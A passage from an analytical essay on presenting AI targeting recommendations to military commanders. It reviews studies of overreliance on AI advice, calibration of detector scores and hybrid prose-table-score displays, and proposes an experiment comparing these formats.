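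People involved in the inquiry say that the school went into Maven with its outdated label and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Gupta relays a Washington Post report in which a former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven had found the school, because it had probably been on US target lists for years. Both accounts could be true if people supplied the target and the software helped to move it up the list. Neither account establishes that a language model wrote anything about the school or that a commander read such text.

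According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, United Nations investigators who examined the strike found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They said US forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The people planning an attack have that duty whatever software they use.

The 2019 note is the most interesting detail for the argument about prose. A row of fields tends to leave out evidence like an analyst's remark, and a language model with access to both systems might have included it in a paragraph about the site. But if the systems had been connected, an ordinary search would probably have found the note too. Without the connection, a model would have written a fluent paragraph describing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

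Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Checking targets this way seems a better use of the software than writing another argument for a strike, but the account comes from a single anonymous source and doesn't show how many problems the functions miss or how many false alarms they raise.

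### West Point cadets and an AI adviser

Controlled studies with military participants avoid many of these uncertainties because the researchers know the right answers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

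Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with 10 or 7 seconds each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

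| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The researchers emphasise the second row, but the third is more useful for judging overreliance because it leaves out rounds when the advice was right. Its figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, attitudes to AI and practice scores. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

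This is encouraging evidence against the idea that military training makes people obey machines. But it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to that training. A practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, so many members of the public had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The statistical adjustment should reduce this problem, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and chatbots became common in between.

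The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which looks doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet in about half of those, or 262. The researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to have counted a cadet who kept a correct answer as rejecting the advice that confirmed it.

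Everyone received the same kind of short recommendation, so the study does not compare prose with a table, a score or any other format. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told, in one sentence of background, that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets' response would be sensible if the description were true. But the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A written recommendation that includes a claim about its own reliability could have the same effect.

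The order of events also matters. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but a commander who opens a written recommendation may see its conclusion before forming a view of the target.

### Brazilian analysts and an offline model

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested something closer to a chat interface for the Brazilian Air Force. Their assistant runs offline, retrieves passages from technical manuals and cites them in its answers. It is meant to help image analysts identify equipment such as radars and antennas.

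Four experienced analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on the basics of electromagnetic waves and antennas, using only the manual. Three language models took the same test on a laptop. Each model took it twice, once giving only the letter of its answer and once adding a justification of two to four lines.

| | Correct out of 10 | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts, on average | 9.5 | 26.5 |
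| Qwen 2.5, letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1, letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, with justification | 5 | 7.4 |

The paper says the system matched the human score of 8, but only one of the four analysts scored that low, and the other three got everything right. The advertised time of 7.1 minutes is also for the version that gives no reasons. Qwen took almost three times as long when it gave reasons, which the researchers consider essential for checking the system's work, and an analyst would still have had to read them. A faster computer would shorten these times, and newer models would probably score higher.

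Llama did worse when it had to justify its answers. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the justification led the model to a wrong answer consistent with that mistake. This is plausible, but a difference of two questions out of ten could easily be chance, and the researchers also changed a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

No analyst used the assistant in this pilot, so it cannot show whether the assistant improved anyone's understanding. The researchers also did not compare prose with another format. During system testing, however, a reviewer who disliked an unstructured description of a target left the comment "Always structure target descriptions using numbered lists to facilitate rapid reading". The software added this as a rule and soon wrote all such descriptions as lists. The comment shows only that one person using a chat interface preferred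 less prose.

The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the work at 6.0 out of 7 for mental demand and 5.0 for effort, so an assistant might save them work. In the next stage, the same analysts will write a report with the assistant and rate their workload, the assistant's usability, their trust in it and their willingness to adopt it. Good ratings would show that analysts find the work easier, but not that their reports are more accurate. The researchers could test accuracy by having an independent expert mark the reports. They could also give some analysts only the retrieved manual pages, to see whether the model's prose adds anything to the search.

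## Displays that combine prose, evidence tables and calibrated scores

A designer can combine sentences and numbers in a *hybrid display*, which puts a short written rationale beside an evidence table and a score checked against past results. This lets the designer use each format for what it does best, but the reader has more to get through and the parts may be inconsistent.

### The truck on a hybrid display

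Here is an invented hybrid display for the truck at 15:00. Staff have checked 40 earlier detections with scores close to 0.91 in the same district, and 30 of them were launchers.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The detector labels this truck a launcher, but an image note describes a crane arm. Get another image before deciding on a strike, because no sensor has detected the truck for 47 minutes. |
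| Leading alternative | Crane lorry |
| Detector score | 75% launcher (95% interval 60–86%), based on 40 past detections in this district. Does not include the other two reports. |
| Unknown | Where the truck is now (probably within 14 km). Whether the radio was in it. How many civilians are nearby. |
| Assumptions | The image and the detection show the same truck. Crews here do not fit dummy crane arms. |

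| Evidence | Source | Age | Launcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector ranked launcher above two kinds of lorry | Aerial image | 47 min | For |
| Flatbed with crane arm, partly under tarpaulin | Image note | 55 min | Against |
| Radio of a type launchers carry, within 10 km | Signals report | 70 min | For, if from this truck |

The rationale opens with the disagreement between the detector and the image note, so a reader who stops after one sentence still sees it. The recommended action is separate from the probability, as it can be in BI-RADS reports, because a 75% chance should lead to different decisions in an empty field and beside a market.

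The evidence table resembles the Navy prototype's "basis for assessment" module but also lists each item's source and age. Software should keep the ages up to date and merge reports that share a source.

An unknown is a question staff could try to answer, such as how many civilians are nearby, while an assumption is a claim the assessment depends on.

The leading alternative shows what a strike would probably hit if the label is wrong. There is some evidence that comparing a choice with an alternative affects readers. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that choose actions from stored beliefs and goals. He analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations of the machines' actions, another read why the machines had done one thing instead of another, and a third read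 no explanation.

People trusted the robot and the drone more when given comparisons than when given full explanations, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less sure that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. The study did not test wrong actions, so it cannot show whether comparisons help people notice a bad recommendation.

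The choice of alternative also affects what an explanation leaves out. In one scenario, the explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation in that scenario. If the truck display compared a launcher only with a covered lorry, it could also leave out the crane arm.

The 75% score covers only the detector. If the reports are independent, the earlier rough multipliers for the signals report (1 to 5) and the crane arm (1/20 to 1/2) give an overall chance of a launcher between 13% and 88%. The display therefore has to state what the score excludes. Staff could calibrate their overall assessments by the same method, but they would need a record of past assessments and their outcomes.

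### Turning 0.91 into 75%

Calibrating a score takes four steps:

1. Collect past detections for which someone later established what the object was.
2. Group them by raw score, for example from 0.88 to 0.94.
3. Work out what share of each group the detector labelled correctly.
4. When a new detection arrives, show its group's share instead of the raw score.

In the truck's group, 30 of 40 detections were correct, so the display shows 75%. But 40 cases is a small sample, and another 40 would probably give a somewhat different share. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

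$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.75$ and $n = 40$, the interval runs from 60% to 86%. It would run from 71% to 79% if 300 of 400 detections had been correct, and from 30% to 95% if three of four had been. Wider groups contain more cases and give narrower intervals, but they treat quite different raw scores as the same.

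The past cases used to calibrate a score also need to resemble the new one. With the same detector, a score of 0.91 would mean a 75% chance that a vehicle is a launcher in a place where launchers make up about 23% of the vehicles examined, but only a 17% chance on the road where they make up 2%. A record collected near known launch sites should therefore not be used to calibrate scores for ordinary traffic.

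### Measuring calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises how far a set of scores is from the results. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

where $N$ is the total number of cases, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that were correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average score. Here is an invented record of 100 detections:

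| Average raw score | Detections | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 40 | 30 (75%) | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.4\times0.16+0.4\times0.10+0.2\times0.05=0.114$, or about 11 percentage points. This average understates the error in the group that matters most for a strike. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends looking at the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any group, which is 16 points here.

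*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) acknowledges that expected calibration error (ECE) is sensitive to how researchers group the scores. Suppose 100 objects have a score of 0.60 and 50 of them are launchers, while another 100 have a score of 0.70 and 80 of them are launchers. Each group's score is off by 10 percentage points. If the groups are combined, the average score is 0.65 and 65% of the objects are launchers, so the calculated error is zero.

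A low ECE does not mean that the score helps to tell correct detections from false ones. If 75% of all detections were launchers, a display that showed 75% for every detection would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone decide which to doubt. Replacing raw scores with the rates observed in a set of cases also brings the ECE to zero on that set, so a buyer should measure the error on new cases.

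### Why confirmation is hard in war

A force that confirms only a few targets a month may need many months to collect 40 cases with similar scores. By then the enemy may have changed its vehicles or camouflage.

A bigger problem is which cases staff confirm, because more data will not fix it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a medical paper, explains that *selective labels* arise when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of cardiac arrest patients, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe.

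A targeting staff could easily have the same problem. Suppose a detector gives 100 trucks a score near 0.91. Staff investigate the 40 that show other signs of being launchers, and 30 of them are. They don't investigate the other 60, of which 18 are launchers. The display gives the launcher rate as 75%, with an interval of 60% to 86%, but the true rate is 48%. If staff kept choosing trucks this way, more cases would narrow the interval but keep it centered near 75%.

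Checking every detection would solve this particular problem. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulated tests of algorithms that flag patients' records, in which reviewers checked all the flagged patients but only some of the others. The estimated share of flagged patients who had the condition remained accurate, but other performance measures were substantially off until the researchers corrected for how they had sampled the unflagged patients.

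A military staff could follow up a random sample of detections, including ones it does not plan to strike, and a smaller sample of vehicles that the detector did not flag. The staff could use the results to correct the score and estimate how many launchers the detector misses. But this would take drones away from other work, and the enemy might shoot them down.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that detectors often become overconfident or underconfident in new settings and are hard to recalibrate without confirmed cases from those settings. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), a network's area under the curve fell from 0.94 on ordinary images to 0.68 on dark ones. Standard recalibration reduced the error in the network's confidence but worked less well on dark, blurred or delayed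 input.

Even successful recalibration does not restore information the sensor has lost. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration made a detector's scores more accurate in fog, although the detector still located objects less accurately. A commander would then have a more accurate score, but the detector would still be worse at locating targets.

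If there are too few comparable cases to calibrate the score, the display should show "not calibrated: 4 confirmed cases" instead of a percentage. This looks less impressive than 0.91, but it gives the commander a reason to look for other evidence.

### Experiments with parts of the design

No public experiment seems to have tested this whole design with targeting staff, but several have tested parts of it on other tasks.

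In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers each reviewed eight factual claims. For every claim, an AI system gave a verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that participants could open on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict and another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

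| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

People who read explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence, but they did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. The $d'$ calculated from the figures is about 1 for all three groups. Perhaps the explanations pointed people to the passages they needed, since each one cited specific evidence. The study cannot show how much the evidence helped, because every group had access to it.

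In an early version of the experiment, the researchers asked a few people to judge whether the claims were true, with no time limit. These people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task so that participants would pay attention to the AI. A commander with a short evidence table and enough time might not need the recommendation either.

A score can help when the reader cannot see the evidence. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), He, Srinivasan and colleagues showed people a model's answer to a question about a hidden image, along with the model's explanation. They calculated one score for how many of the explanation's details a second model could confirm in the image, and another for how well the explanation ruled out other answers. In one example, the model wrongly concluded that it was noon in a photo, and its explanation mentioned a clock but not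 the time on it.

On one set of questions, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. Randomly generated scores did not help as much, so having a number on the screen does not fully explain the benefit. Scores with lower calibration error also tended to lead to better decisions. Each condition had only 30 participants per set of questions, and the accuracy figures exclude everyone who answered "unsure". The gains are still relevant to a superior who receives a one-page brief without the imagery.

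Marking the doubtful parts of a text can save checking time. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that highlights questionable phrases in a long AI-written answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used the tool on one answer and a simpler display, which labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, on another. They could make five checks per answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

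Participants wasted an average of 0.13 checks on error-free text with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 using the simpler display. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8 and wrote better handover notes. But their judgments of the text they checked were not significantly more accurate (72.5% compared with 62.5%). The tool seems to have helped them decide what to check more than it helped them judge what they found.

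The closest test of a hybrid display comes from computer security. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. Each person saw four alerts in each of four styles. One of these, the "what if" style, explained which change in the facts would alter the recommendation. Another, the hybrid, showed a confidence bar with a short rationale that users could open.

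| Style | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What if | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The hybrid did best, although its lead over the "what if" style was not statistically significant. This evidence is encouraging but weak. With four alerts per style, one answer changes a person's score by 25 points. The paper also reports an *F* statistic of 18.4, but differences of this size would give about 3 if people's mistakes were independent. Some of that gap might be because the alerts varied widely in difficulty.

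Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how often people accepted wrong advice. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, so it does not measure how well people could tell correct advice from wrong advice.

### How a hybrid display can fail

Some readers will read the rationale and skip the table. In the fact-checking experiment, participants had to click to see the evidence, and many of those given explanations did not open all of it. A three-row table can stay open all the time. The designer can also put it above the rationale, so the reader sees the crane arm before reading any argument about it.

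The score may influence a commander more than anything else on the screen. People often adjust too little from the first number they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. None of these experiments tested anchoring directly, but He and colleagues found that people made nearly the same decisions when the researchers swapped the labels on the scores. A commander might read "detector score 75%" as the chance that the whole assessment is right, regardless of what the small print says about the other reports. Asking for the commander's own estimate before showing the score might help, but it takes time.

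The prose can also convey more confidence than the score. In one example from Warren and colleagues, the system judged a claim about windmills to be false with 31% certainty, but its explanation gave three confident paragraphs on why the claim was false. The figure is also confusing because it looks like the chance that the verdict is right. With only two possible verdicts, a 31% chance of being right would make the other verdict the better choice. The researchers had instead calculated certainty from how evenly the model divided its probability between the verdicts.

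A designer can prevent some contradictions by having software, rather than the language model, choose the probability word from the calibrated score. Under Directive 203, for example, a score of 75% is "likely". The software would also have to rewrite the rationale whenever the score or the evidence changed.

Clutter will probably get worse over time, because every mistake gives someone a reason to add another row. The truck display already has about 145 words and takes about 37 seconds to read in full, compared with 23 seconds for the original paragraph. The display can save time only if readers can find what they need without reading all of it. Eight of the 18 people who used U-Lens complained of too much information or overlapping fields.

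Readers may ignore whatever a display does not highlight. One U-Lens participant said there was "no way" they would check a sentence that the tool had not marked. A table with nothing under "against" may mean that no contradicting report exists, or that the software failed to retrieve one. The display should list the databases the software searched, although this list cannot reveal a report stored elsewhere.

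### A test on the same cases

A fair test would show trained officers the same cases in four formats:

- a written recommendation
- a calibrated score with the usual map fields
- the full hybrid
- the hybrid without its written rationale

Officers using any format could open the underlying reports. Each officer would see a case only once, and the researchers would rotate the formats so that every case appeared equally often in each. The fourth format matters most to a buyer because it shows whether the language model's prose adds anything to a good table and score.

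Suppose there are 160 cases, each with a recommendation to strike. The records support the strike in half of them. In the other half, the recommendation is deliberately weak. It might explain away a contradicting image, treat an old sighting as current, count one signal twice, or use a score calibrated in another district. The weak recommendations should be as fluent as the strong ones and should not be written by the vendor.

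A weak recommendation is sometimes right by luck, so scoring officers only by whether each recommendation was correct would reward some careless approvals. An independent panel should decide beforehand which recommendations the available evidence supports. The researchers would then calculate $d'$ from how often officers accepted the supported and unsupported ones.

Each of 40 officers would review 20 strong and 20 weak recommendations per format. If they accepted about 85% of the strong ones and half of the weak ones, the standard error of the difference in $d'$ between two formats would be about 0.10. The test would detect a difference of 0.3 about 85% of the time if the formats affected most officers similarly.

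Half the cases could have a 30-second limit and the rest two minutes, so each officer would spend at most three hours and 20 minutes on them. The researchers should also record decision times, which reports officers opened, their answers to blank-screen questions and which format they liked.

Officers who know that half the recommendations are weak will probably check more carefully than they would at work. A second session should therefore include only one weak recommendation in 20, and the researchers should not tell officers the rate. This session would show whether any format keeps officers checking after a long run of good advice. Each officer would see few weak cases, so the researchers would have to combine results across officers.

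The prose is worth including if officers reject more weak recommendations with the full hybrid than with the version without the rationale, and still accept the strong ones. If the two versions do equally well, the buyer can spend the money on confirming more past detections instead.
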